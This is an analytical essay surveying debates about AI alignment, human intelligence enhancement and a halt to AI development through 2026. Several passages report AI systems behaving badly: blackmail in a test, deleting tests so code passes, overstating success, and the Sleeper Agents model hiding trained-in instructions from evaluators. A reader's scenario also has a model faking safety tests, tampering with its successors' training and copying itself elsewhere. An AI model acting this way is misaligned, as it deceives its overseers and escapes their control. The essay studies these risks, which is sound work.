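This reverses the priority he had defended in 2008, when he worked directly on Friendly AI because he expected enhancement to come too late. Enhancement still looked slow, but he had lost confidence in the direct approach. If ordinary researchers have almost no chance of success, they lose very little by waiting for enhancement.

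The strategy also depends on being able to wait, which requires a halt to AGI development. Yudkowsky had not found a reason to think a halt likely. *AGI Ruin* argues that people cannot simply decide not to build AGI, because suitable chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. If the leading developers all held back, they would only postpone the problem unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. Yudkowsky therefore advised humanity to "back off and augment" without much hope that it would.

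Kosoy asked how augmented people would solve the problem, if not with a clever theory and some safe experiments. Yudkowsky replied that they could solve it however they liked, once they were "past the point of expecting things to work that sometimes don't work". He had some guesses, but said any group that still needed his hints should wait and augment harder. Another member found this coy. The answer is incomplete, because enhanced researchers would face the same single try and could run much the same experiments.

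The reply does identify the ability he is looking for, which separates the right-hand column of the table from the left. His 2026 essay also describes it, saying that the first skill of a wise engineer in an unforgiving field is to recognise projects far beyond their understanding. Enhanced researchers with this skill might begin by telling everyone that they were not ready to build a superintelligence, much as Dai predicted in 2011.

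People can accept Yudkowsky's advice to stop advancing AI capabilities without accepting his advice to enhance human intelligence. Kosoy also wants to stop advancing capabilities, but would use the time for theory and for experiments on existing algorithms. Kosoy is more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because of optimism about Kosoy's own research programme. Bensinger and colleagues say that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers, but they don't say that those researchers must be enhanced.

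To show that enhancement is necessary, Yudkowsky would have to show that ordinary people would fail at alignment even with many decades to work on it. Most of his evidence is that he and his colleagues have tried for about twenty years and made little progress. Paul Christiano thinks this is weak evidence about how hard the problem is, because society as a whole has put very little effort into it. He adds that MIRI would probably also fail at most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely.

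### The case that people can learn as they go

That remark comes from the best-known reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano's *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that alignment has to work on the first critical try. He also thinks there is a good chance that powerful AI systems will deliberately and permanently take control from humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He expects that nothing will force companies to solve alignment until it is too late, because they can make valuable products without solving it. On some of the most important questions, he thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of experience.

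Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of treating the claim that alignment must work on the first critical try as if it meant that people can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argues that researchers can already build small models of alignment failures. They can also set standards for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, and test whether they have met them. He concludes that having only one critical try makes the problem vastly harder for institutions, which may push ahead without a solution, but has a smaller effect on the scientific problem. The researcher Sam Marks likewise complained that talk of a first critical try downplays trial and error on all the other tries.

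Christiano's confidence in experiments depends on his expectation that AI will improve gradually. He expects developers to keep training a system as it becomes more capable, so their methods never have to work across a sudden jump from a weak system to a brilliant one. Before any AI can design the molecular machines in Yudkowsky's scenarios, he expects other AIs to have done things almost as impressive. He also argues that an AI could not easily hide its abilities while it waited for an opportunity, because developers train systems to do impressive things and the training would remove those that held back.

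Christiano also does not accept that deception makes half of the problems invisible. He argues that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they have lost anyway, and if they solve it, they can then study the remaining problems. This is a good answer if researchers can tell that they have solved deception. But a partial solution that taught systems to deceive people more skilfully would look like success, and researchers would then study the remaining problems in systems that were misleading them.

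Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) go much further than Christiano in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating human labour. They point out that engineers made cars, aircraft and electricity safe by releasing successive versions, watching what went wrong and fixing it. They say OpenAI made its language models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by the same process, rather than by finding one solution to alignment.

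They see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it could not easily take over the world. AI systems will spend time in the same middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people will use that time to notice and correct problems. Barnett and colleagues make the same point about genetic enhancement. After many generations it could produce people able to defeat everyone else, yet nobody would say humanity had only one try at making it safe, because people could learn from many intermediate stages.

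This last comparison supports their opponents' case as much as their own. A generation of enhanced people would take more than twenty years to grow up, so society could watch each stage for decades before deciding on the next, whereas AI developers replace their models within months. How long people have to study each stage, and whether they can stop, matters more than the number of stages.

Barnett and colleagues also dispute Yudkowsky and Soares's reason for expecting AIs to end up with the wrong goals. The book compares training an AI to evolution, which selected people for having offspring but gave them many other desires. Evolution could change only the genome, which holds none of what a person learns during their lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, directly adjusts every connection in the network. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer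 to how a person learns from their upbringing. A child raised where everyone believes that charging interest on loans is wrong will very probably believe it too.

Christiano prefers a comparison with animal breeding. He expects that if people bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, these traits would last across the whole present range of human ability. With careful breeders, they might break down only very far beyond that range. Kosoy replies that the people being bred might learn to game whatever the breeders measured. The comparison with breeding is therefore more hopeful than the one with evolution, but even on Christiano's account breeding plausibly fails at some level of ability, and superintelligence is by definition far beyond human ability.

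### Whether the theory can be tested

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. Millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations that the training data never covered, and hardly ever catch one plotting to kill anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is weak evidence, because developers trained the systems repeatedly until they behaved in a friendly way. Barnett and colleagues argue that someone could discount the friendliness of a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office in the same way. The coworker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence.

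The charge is partly fair. If weak systems will behave well whether or not strong ones are dangerous, their good behaviour cannot refute the theory, and Yudkowsky and Soares should not count bad behaviour in weak systems as strong support for it either. But the cookies are a poor comparison, because people trust a colleague after long experience with other people, including many who could have done harm and did not, while nobody has any experience with an AI that could have overpowered humanity.

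The opposing theory has a similar weakness because it also extrapolates, though from a longer record. Engineers have seen lessons from one model apply to the next many times, but all of those models were too weak to take over. The theory assumes that the lessons will still apply to models strong enough to do so.

Kosoy shares Christiano's view that Yudkowsky is often overconfident and gives too little argument for large claims. But Kosoy adds, crediting the idea to Yudkowsky, that unknowns are more likely to hurt than help. If engineers overlook something important in a rocket design, the rocket is much more likely to explode than to turn out unexpectedly fuel-efficient. A good future is a narrow target in the same way, so every unknown lowers the chance of hitting it. This is a reason for caution even if nobody can name the fatal flaw, though it is a weaker reason to think that failure is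 nearly certain.

### Gradual progress and sudden danger

In his 2026 essay Yudkowsky denies ever claiming that nothing can be learned from experiments, or that everything will happen in an instant. He gives the example of France, which began building the Maginot Line, a chain of border fortifications, in 1929, using the lessons of the First World War. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would give them time to bring up troops. In 1940 the Germans crossed it faster than that, and France fell. The invasion was gradual, with one battalion following another across the border, and France could survive losing any particular skirmish. But it could not learn and rebuild its defences before the next battalion arrived.

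The example shows why gradual progress may not be enough, but it doesn't establish the odds of success. The German attackers also had only one try, and they succeeded. Success depends on whether people can correct their mistakes faster than the danger grows.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a 2026 LessWrong post by lc, argued that the methods people used to align GPT-3 never had to work on GPT-5.4. People needed only methods that would carry over from each model to the next, such as from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. One reader replied that danger may follow the function max(*x*, 0), staying at zero for a long time while capability rises steadily, then suddenly starting to climb. In the reader's scenario, several models in a row look harmless and pass every safety test. A slightly later model, no bigger an improvement on its predecessor than the earlier ones were,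 fakes the tests until the company puts it to work internally, then tampers with the training of its successors and copies itself elsewhere.

Kosoy describes another way in which smooth progress could turn abrupt. Christiano had modelled AI progress with the equation

d*x*/d*t* = *x*²,

where *x* is the level of capability. The more capable AI is, the faster it improves. The solution, *x* = 1/(*T* − *t*), rises smoothly until it becomes infinite at time *T*. Christiano had also suggested that a new technology follows its own smooth curve, which starts below that of the old technology and takes over where the two cross.

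Kosoy combines these ideas. Suppose that AI designed specially to improve itself follows d*x*/d*t* = 5*x*², where the 5 is an invented number. When it overtakes ordinary AI, the two are equally capable, so there is no sudden jump. But if ordinary AI was then five years from becoming infinitely capable, the new kind is only one year away. People who had planned for five more years of experiments would lose four.

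So far progress has looked more like Christiano's picture than Yudkowsky's. lc observed that companies already use AI heavily in AI research without the sharp gain that Yudkowsky expected. Someone else replied that AI had only begun to work on its own for long periods, so both sides should expect this at this stage. According to one participant, Christiano himself has become less sure and now gives a slow transition only a 40 percent chance. He defines a transition as slow if the world economy doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

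The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, calls the idea that a company might stumble on superintelligence overnight the weakest part of their case. The reviewer also thinks they do not prove that waiting for more warning signs would be too dangerous. An overnight jump would make the argument much stronger, but the argument only requires that there is a point after which mistakes are fatal, and that some mistakes stay hidden until then.

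### What current models show

The supplement to the book lists several warning signs from current AI systems, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and another that regularly cheated on coding tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares take these as evidence that AI systems have strange drives of their own. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare and that people also blackmail and cheat, so it looks human rather than alien. One reader thought this hardly mattered, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also be dangerous.

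Developers can make some of these faults rarer. A participant in the discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* noted that earlier models sometimes deleted a program's tests so that none would fail, and that newer models do this less.

This supports Christiano's side, because people found the fault while it was still harmless, and the improvement suggests that training neural networks does not have to produce this kind of cheating.

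The lowest cheating rate is still one run in 125. If each run carried that risk independently, the model would be more likely than not to cheat at least once in a hundred runs. A company can tolerate this in a product because it can catch the cheating and fix it, but the same rate would be unacceptable if a single failure were fatal. Cheating on a task is very different from trying to seize power, so a system that cheats may never try to seize power, and a low cheating rate is only weak evidence that a system would turn down power.

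A low rate of cheating could also mean either that a model has lost the inclination to cheat or that it has become better at telling when someone is testing it. Others in the discussion of lc's post pointed out that the newest models still tend to make their work look more successful than it is. Developers may have made the models more honest, or they may have removed a crude form of dishonesty and left a subtler one. *AGI Ruin* warned of problems that a first patch suppresses but that return when models become more capable.

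Researchers have also seen behavior closer to Yudkowsky's central worry. Bensinger and colleagues write that the model in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* paper of January 2024 had received secret instructions in training and could hide them during evaluations. It also tried, incompetently, to work out when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it and it could carry out the instructions. The safety lab Apollo Research reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024.

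Anthropic's researchers deliberately gave their model its secret instructions, so the experiment does not show that a model would acquire such aims by itself. Christiano had predicted that researchers would be able to study such behaviour before it became dangerous, and both findings support his prediction. They are also consistent with Yudkowsky's guess that deception appears about halfway through the list of problems, in which case the other half are still to come. Both men expected to see deception in a system too weak to do much harm.

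People also draw opposite conclusions from AI systems' first clumsy attempts to plot against their evaluators. Christiano's side sees a chance to study the problem while AI systems are still bad at hiding it. Bensinger and colleagues say that the first systems to try this are bound to be bad at it, and that some observers therefore dismiss the threat too early.

None of these findings shows whether a correction that works on today's models will work on one that could win a conflict with humanity. Researchers have so far tested only systems that could not win such a conflict, and a system that understood its situation would know that it couldn't. One commenter on lc's post argued that Anthropic's assurances have the same limit. The company concludes that its models are not secretly misaligned partly because they lack the ability to hide it, and that reason weakens as models become more capable.

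Researchers could narrow the disagreement without running a dangerous system. Before training each new model, they could write down which faults they expected it to have and which existing corrections they expected to still work, then check. If they were usually right over many generations of models, the share of flaws that appear late would look small, and people of extraordinary judgement would be less necessary. Frequent surprises would suggest that ordinary researchers do not understand their systems well enough to continue. The predictions would be tested only on systems too weak to take over, but a perfect record would still give people a much better basis than they have now for deciding how far to trust the next step.

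## 2025 and early 2026: Enhanced researchers as a plan, and the case that they would add to the risk

In 2022, Yudkowsky advised humanity to "back off and augment" without saying who should do what. The online supplement to his and Soares's 2025 book comes closer to a plan. Governments would first shut down the companies that build frontier AI. Biologists would then slowly raise the intelligence of many people to a level "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann. These researchers would have years or decades to work out how to make a superintelligence with reliably good goals. They would build it from a theory they understood, whereas today's developers grow an AI by training it and then find out how it behaves.

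The plan is only a sketch. According to *Why would making humans smarter help?*, several biotechnology researchers have told Yudkowsky and Soares about approaches that look promising in the near term, but the two do not choose a method or estimate a cost. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* asks funders, biologists, regulators and capable generalists to get in touch. Some money has since become available, and in April 2026 Benson-Tilsen, posting as TsviBT, was looking for scientists with projects that needed funding (*SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see*, 2026).

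Yudkowsky and Soares want the extra ability mainly for better judgement. They note that scientists often cling to a favourite theory until the evidence against it is overwhelming, and sometimes until they die. The alchemists lost only time and money by continuing to believe they could make gold. Enhanced researchers are supposed to catch themselves rationalising, so that when they expect an idea to work, it always does.

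Yudkowsky and Soares cite general relativity as evidence that a person can reach a correct theory by thinking hard about slight evidence. But in 1913 Einstein published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. He defended it for about two years and even argued that equations of the kind he later adopted could not work. When he replaced it in late 1915, he could check the new version against an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier. The case supports the claim that a few people need much less evidence than others, but it gives less support to the hope that such people know when they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that this is why they want people smarter than Einstein, but no such person is known yet.

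Yudkowsky and Soares insist that the plan cannot run alongside AI development. They allow that weaker AI systems might help biologists find a way to make people much smarter than Einstein, but they think even those people probably could not design a safe superintelligence while competitors were hurrying to build an unsafe one. The plan is also not a way for a responsible country to win the race. *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, another page of the supplement, argues that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence if nobody knows how to give it good goals, since its preferences are not "sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest".

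Yudkowsky and Soares invite people who dislike enhancement to support the halt anyway. They say the argument over whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised can wait until the immediate danger has passed. But if genetic methods take thirty years to produce researchers, every year that governments spend on that argument adds a year to the halt.

### The politics of a halt in December 2026

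In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt was impossible. It still looks unlikely, but politicians now argue about it openly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) reported that two of his main competitors agreed. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) observed that putting a slowdown into practice would be harder than agreeing to it.

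Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that goes further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban developing or deploying any AI system that matched or exceeded human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that the bill would ban systems with certain "precursor" traits, such as the ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design weapons of mass destruction.

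The bill does not quite match what Yudkowsky and Soares need. Its pause on advanced AI ends once the rules exist, which might take a few years, but genetically enhanced researchers are about thirty years away. Its ban on superintelligence is permanent, as Cappelletti (2026) notes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. It would therefore outlaw even an aligned superintelligence, so a later Congress would have to lift the ban before enhanced researchers could build one. The bill also commits the United States to seeking a ban in other countries, but it cannot impose one there. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement.

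*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Congress has not acted on the bill since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. The Democratic majorities make a hearing more likely, but President Trump can veto the bill until January 2029. Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning, and Roll Call quotes him opposing a "globalist scheme to control" it.

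The American and Chinese governments have at least started talking. In September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the two presidents agreed in November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That agreement does not slow the development of more powerful systems.

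Public opinion is more favourable. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But a halt would have to last for decades, even if public opinion changed. On the fastest schedule for genetic enhancement, the first strongly enhanced children would turn 25 in 2058. Americans will vote in eight presidential elections before then, and every winner would have to keep the halt in force.

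### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

Enhancement would also affect the risk from AI by making people smarter who never work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen had always assumed that raising human intelligence was good. After several people asked whether it would just produce more people building dangerous AI, he wrote two essays on the question. *HIA and X-risk part 1*, from November 2025, gives the case that enhancement would reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

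Benson-Tilsen begins with Bostrom and Ord's Reversal Test, which defenders of enhancement had already used on LessWrong. He doubts that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk, or that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest, so he infers that more intelligence should reduce it.

Benson-Tilsen admits that this is not really a proof, and someone who cares only about AI risk could reject its first step, because a somewhat less able humanity might never have invented neural networks or the chips that run them. Benson-Tilsen later offered another objection to the test, which is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are, so a rapid change could leave society less able to control dangerous technology. If so, the present level of intelligence might be the safest for now, and that would not be a coincidence. This objection applies mainly to sudden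 change, whereas enhancement before birth would change a population over generations.

He next argues that abundance would give people less reason to gamble on superhuman AI, since millions of gifted scientists would already be finding cures for diseases. AI developers would also find it harder to justify themselves in public, and a richer society could spend more on monitoring their research and negotiating treaties.

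One reader of a later post replied that companies are building AI because they think they can and because they expect machines to arrive sooner, cost less and work without sleep, not because they fear a shortage of clever humans. That is probably true of companies. But voters and governments would have to maintain a halt for decades, and they may care a great deal whether there is another way to get the cures.

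Benson-Tilsen also argues that good outcomes require more ideas than bad ones, because most ways of rearranging the world are useless or harmful. The difference is greater when people get only one try. Someone who wants a powerful AI and does not care about its goals can use trial and error, because the failures leave everyone alive, but someone who wants a good one cannot learn this way and has to rely on understanding. Extra intelligence should therefore help alignment more than it helps capabilities research, as Bostrom had expected.

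More able people might also see the danger sooner. Benson-Tilsen compares them to people who understand exponential growth so well that the first thousand cases of a new disease alarm them. He hopes smarter leaders of AI research would stop once they understood what they were building. If a large group of obviously more able people agreed that the work was too dangerous, other researchers might lose the will to continue.

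In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies agreed that development should slow down, but they continued it, and each had reason to expect that the others would not stop. This is discouraging for the hope about leaders, since seeing the danger is not enough to escape a race. Seeing it might still make people more willing to accept a halt that bound everyone.

### Where the extra talent would go

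In January 2026 Benson-Tilsen published *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which lists every reason he could think of why enhancement might increase the risk. He does not believe all of them, but some give him "real pause". He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone, because restricting it to good people would be unfair and mostly unworkable.

Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, imagine candidates who are visibly altruistic from the start. An institution could select such people for a treatment that worked on adults. It could not select embryos this way, because nobody can observe how altruistic an embryo will become, and parents would decide for their own reasons. If the genetic methods succeed first, most enhanced people will therefore have no obligation to the plan and will choose their own careers.

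Benson-Tilsen suspects that many enhanced people would choose to work on AI. Capabilities research offers money, status and interesting puzzles, and it already attracts gifted young people despite years of public warnings. Thousands of them can also work usefully at the same time, because an engineer can try an idea on an existing system, see whether it helps and combine it with other people's improvements.

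He thinks alignment research offers much less to work on, because its most important problems appear only in systems too dangerous to build. Progress often means learning that a whole class of solutions cannot work. He compares it to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that several broad methods cannot settle it, and anyone who does not know these results may waste years trying one. In such a field, people must absorb each discovery before they can look for the next, and extra researchers tend to duplicate one another's work.

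This objection rests on the same view of alignment that makes enhancement seem necessary. Christiano expects experiments on weaker systems to teach researchers most of what they need to know. If he is right, alignment could make use of new talent much as capabilities research does, but unenhanced researchers might also be able to solve it.

Benson-Tilsen concludes that capabilities research would gain from a larger number of fairly intelligent people, whereas alignment would gain mostly from a larger number of extremely intelligent ones. So the strength of the enhancement matters a great deal. Suppose a cheap and popular method raised everyone's IQ by 7.5 points, or half a standard deviation. On a perfect bell curve, the number of people above 115 would nearly double, while the number above 145 would be 4.6 times as large and the number above 160 about seven times as large.

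The rarer an ability is, the larger the factor by which it would thus become more common, which is good for alignment. But the expected number of people with an IQ above 205, Benson-Tilsen's target, would rise only from 0.01 to 0.3. If alignment needs such people, modestly enhancing everybody would give capabilities research many more talented people but probably not produce the ones alignment needs.

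### How enhancement could weaken a halt

Benson-Tilsen expects greater intelligence to speed up research more than regulation. Campaigners have to explain the danger to millions of people, who need time to think about it. Policymakers have other business and must bargain with one another. Most adults would not be enhanced, so they would do none of this much faster. Lobbyists for AI companies might also gain more from clever recruits than campaigners would.

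He also distinguishes "Red" research, which scales up ideas that already work, from "Blue" research, which looks for new ones. Red research needs large data centres, which inspectors can detect by their chips, heat and electricity use. Blue research needs only able people with ordinary computers. Enhancement would accelerate Blue research more because it depends more on difficult ideas.

The easiest halt to enforce is a ban on large training runs, which would stop Red research but leave Blue research almost unaffected. Over thirty years, theorists could find ways to build a dangerous AI on so little hardware that inspectors could no longer tell a forbidden project from an ordinary business. Benson-Tilsen thinks the researchers might eventually escape regulation altogether, as people who evade taxes or pirate films sometimes do.

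Enhancement might also make it harder to halt AI development. Countries that quarrelled over enhancement could fail to cooperate on AI, and a government willing to defy international pressure against enhancement might also defy a ban on AI. AI developers might hurry to finish their work before enhanced people were old enough to stop them.

The subject is already divisive among people who worry about AI. In March 2026, Benson-Tilsen (posting as TsviBT) recommended enhancement to the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good, in *New cause area* (2026). One reader answered that repeated debates about eugenics harmed the movement's work in poor countries and drove away people from racial groups that eugenics had harmed. Another pointed out that inventors do not decide how society uses a technology, and that people who regard another group as genetically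 inferior have usually mistreated it.

Benson-Tilsen replied that he opposed eugenic policies, and that enhanced children would vary so much that no clear line would separate them from others. He wants the technology to be cheap and legal for everyone, partly to prevent a small enhanced class from forming. Even if he is right about the ethics, a campaign for a halt would lose supporters by also having to defend enhancement, so Yudkowsky and Soares have good reason to keep the two issues separate.

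### Guidance and wisdom

Societies influence gifted people by teaching them values, arguing with them, giving them companions and punishing them when they break the rules. Benson-Tilsen fears that these methods would work less well on people far outside the usual range. Others would struggle to understand what they were doing, or to notice when they were mistaken or lying. The first enhanced people might form a close community whose members all made the same errors. If the public admired them too much, it might let them build an AI before they were ready.

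This resembles the problem of supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors, though the gap in ability would be smaller and people would have twenty years to get to know each child. One reader of TsviBT's post thought the risk might be greater with humans than with AI, because tribal loyalty and bias drive humans. The reader suggested offering free enhancement only to people who also accepted a treatment to make them more compassionate. Nobody has such a treatment, and people would disagree about what counts as moral improvement.

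Benson-Tilsen's broadest objection is that enhancement might make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control. The genetic methods make such an imbalance likely because a laboratory can select only for traits that researchers have measured in very large numbers of people, and they have measured performance on tests rather than wisdom.

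One reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* called this the strongest argument against enhancement. The reader thought that wisdom was easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence but harder to raise biologically, and that collecting enough data on it would take far too long. Von Neumann, one of the two people the plan uses to measure ability, is an awkward example because he favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union early in the Cold War.

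In his earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen had replied that judgement and wisdom are difficult mental tasks too, so more intelligence should improve them. The improvement may be small, since Stanovich and West found that people with greater cognitive ability were almost as prone as others to favour their own opinions.

### Wei Dai's doubt

In 2011, Wei Dai proposed producing more people of von Neumann's ability and delaying AI until they grew up. But he later commented on *HIA and X-risk part 2* that he doubted intelligence was what humanity lacked. He reasoned that if his own IQ was 145, about 11 million people were more intelligent than he was, yet almost all of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, were not trying to do anything about the risk from AI.

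Ten years earlier, Dai might have supposed that these people had never thought about AI. He no longer believed that, and concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly. If so, enhancement would leave humanity's main weakness in place, and might create more and harder strategic problems. As further evidence, Dai noted that people had taken a long time to write down even obvious strategic arguments, and were debating only now, at a late stage, whether to put AI or enhancement first.

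Another commenter objected that 11 million was too many, because test makers set 100 as the average for rich, healthy countries. Dai's corrected estimates were roughly 6 to 7.5 million, but the change doesn't affect his argument.

His observation is compatible with a link between intelligence and concern about AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people work on AI risk and 100 of them have an IQ above 145. Those 100 would be one in 110,000 of Dai's 11 million, and the other 900 would be about one in 9 million of everyone else. The highly intelligent would then be some 80 times as likely to work on AI risk, even though almost none of them did.

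However, the same rate also counts against the plan, because a million new people with an IQ above 145 would add only nine researchers. Drawing more of them into alignment would take something else, such as high salaries, a public programme or an upbringing that made the danger vivid. Governments could use most of those means today to recruit from the millions of very able people already alive. Recruiting them would not solve the problem if it is beyond even them, but during a halt it would be a cheap way to test whether it is.

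Dai thought the most important open question was probably how much strategic competence the world would have after a large enhancement. Benson-Tilsen was still thinking about this, but he tentatively grouped strategic competence with wisdom, deep philosophical ability, understanding other people and organising large groups. In his view, each requires high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More intelligence lets people with those traits achieve much more, and it can also substitute for the traits, but only inefficiently and when there are good ideas to learn from.

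He expects this answer to support both enhancement and research into the missing traits, along with better upbringing and a healthier intellectual culture for enhanced children. The answer also makes selection more important. If only one person in a thousand had the missing traits, an institution that could not recognise them would have to enhance about a thousand people to get one researcher who had them.

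### A race with and without a halt

*HIA and X-risk part 2* also raises the objection that unaligned AI would arrive first even with enhancement. Building an aligned AI requires most of the advances needed for an unaligned one, plus a solution to alignment. Speeding up both kinds of research equally would therefore only bring unaligned AI sooner.

Speeding up alignment research more than capabilities research may not be enough to change this. Suppose, as an illustration, that at the present pace alignment needs 60 years of work and capabilities research needs 20 to produce an AI able to overpower humanity. Enhancement makes alignment research 4 times as fast and capabilities research 1.5 times as fast, which is generous to alignment given the objections above. Alignment then takes 60 ÷ 4 = 15 years, and capabilities research takes 20 ÷ 1.5 = 13.3. The dangerous AI still arrives before alignment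 is solved, and almost seven years earlier than it would have without enhancement.

If a halt doubles the time capabilities research takes, the dangerous AI arrives after 40 ÷ 1.5 = 26.7 years, and alignment research finishes nearly twelve years before that.

These figures make the plan look better than it is, because in them the enhanced researchers start work immediately. With the genetic methods, they would start after about thirty years. The last three rows of the table include that delay, during which people of ordinary ability work on both problems.

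| Enhanced people start work | Effect of the halt on capabilities research | Alignment would take | Dangerous AI arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No halt | 60 years | 20 years |
| Immediately | No halt | 15 | 13.3 |
| Immediately | Takes twice as long | 15 | 26.7 |
| After 30 years | No halt | 37.5 | 20 |
| After 30 years | Takes twice as long | 37.5 | 36.7 |
| After 30 years | Takes three times as long | 37.5 | 50 |

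Without a halt, the dangerous AI arrives ten years before the enhanced researchers start. A halt that doubles the time until it arrives is now slightly too weak, and one that triples that time leaves more than twelve years to spare. Enhancement cannot replace a halt in this example, but it reduces the time governments would have to hold AI back from 60 years to 37.5.

The result also depends on whether the halt applies to ideas as well as data centres. If governments could prevent enhanced people from speeding up capabilities research at all, the halt that doubles the time would be enough, because dangerous AI would arrive after 40 years. If ordinary researchers made no useful progress on alignment, as Yudkowsky fears, the enhanced ones would start from nothing and finish after 45 years, and only the strongest halt in the table lasts that long.

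Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority, but argues in his post as TsviBT that "in the long run, you still need an out", a safe way to end the pause. When a reader suggested that working directly on alignment would be more practical, he answered that he had done so for about a decade, much of it at MIRI, and had concluded that more resources would hardly help at present.

He thinks that enhancement is worth pursuing even if a pause is uncertain, because AI may take longer than most forecasters expect. He roughly estimates that having strong enhancement in forty years instead of fifty could reduce the risk of extinction by about a percentage point. One can get such a figure by multiplying the chance that AI arrives during that decade by the amount that enhanced people would improve the odds of survival. With invented numbers, a 5 percent chance and an improvement of 20 percentage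 points give a reduction of one point. If a halt raised the chance of AI arriving in that decade to 25 percent, the same work on enhancement would reduce the risk by five times as much.

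## 2008 to 2026: Whether enhancement would change what the designers value

Enhanced researchers would need to be able and willing to work on alignment, and they would also need to want roughly what the people who authorised their work wanted. If enhancement changed their values, they might build an AI that did exactly what they intended but pursued aims those people would reject. The researchers would see nothing wrong, because they would judge their new values by those same values.

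This would make the failure hard to detect. If a government asked the researchers whether they still had good values, those who had not changed would sincerely say yes, and so would most of those who had. The government would need evidence besides the researchers' opinion of themselves.

Even a fairly small change in the designers' values could matter. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) criticises programmers who hope to write morality down as a short list of principles. He says that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that an AI serving only ten of them could keep people from harm at the cost of their liberty. An enhanced person would probably keep far more than ten, but a superintelligence built to that person's wishes would neglect any drives that person had lost, everywhere and permanently.

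### The pill that Gandhi would refuse

A well-known thought experiment suggests that intelligent people would protect their own values. Someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. The LessWrong wiki page *preference stability* explains that Gandhi will refuse if he knows what the pill does, because he expects that he would then murder people, which his current values oppose. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. A machine that cared only about making paperclips would refuse to give up that goal because it would then make fewer paperclips.

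The argument works only because Gandhi knows what the pill does. Nobody knows how becoming far more intelligent than anyone alive would affect a person's motives, so kind researchers could not be relied on to refuse a treatment that threatened their kindness. People also cannot foresee being persuaded by an argument they have not yet thought of. If the treatment is given to an embryo, the embryo has no values that would lead it to refuse.

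Refusing is not always right, either. The LessWrong user erratio compared Gandhi with a depressed man who turns down a cure for the same reason. erratio also asked whether it would be ethical to force the pill on Gandhi if only he could kill a researcher who was about to complete an unfriendly AI.

When the effect of a treatment is uncertain, taking it is a gamble. Let *s*₀ be the chance that unenhanced researchers would build an AI with good goals, and *s*₁ the chance that enhanced researchers would do so if their values stayed sound. Let *d* be the chance that enhancement spoils their values. If spoiled values are exactly as bad as any other failure, enhancement improves the odds when

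(1 − *d*) × *s*₁ > *s*₀.

To take invented numbers, if *s*₀ is 5 percent and *s*₁ is 50 percent, enhancement is the better bet unless *d* is above 90 percent. If *s*₀ is instead 40 percent, enhancement is better only if *d* is below 20 percent. Yudkowsky can accept a high risk of value change because he gives ordinary researchers almost no chance, but someone more hopeful about them cannot accept as much. The calculation is too favourable to enhancement if altered values could lead to something worse than extinction, such as a future of deliberate cruelty. Even a small chance of that might outweigh the benefit.

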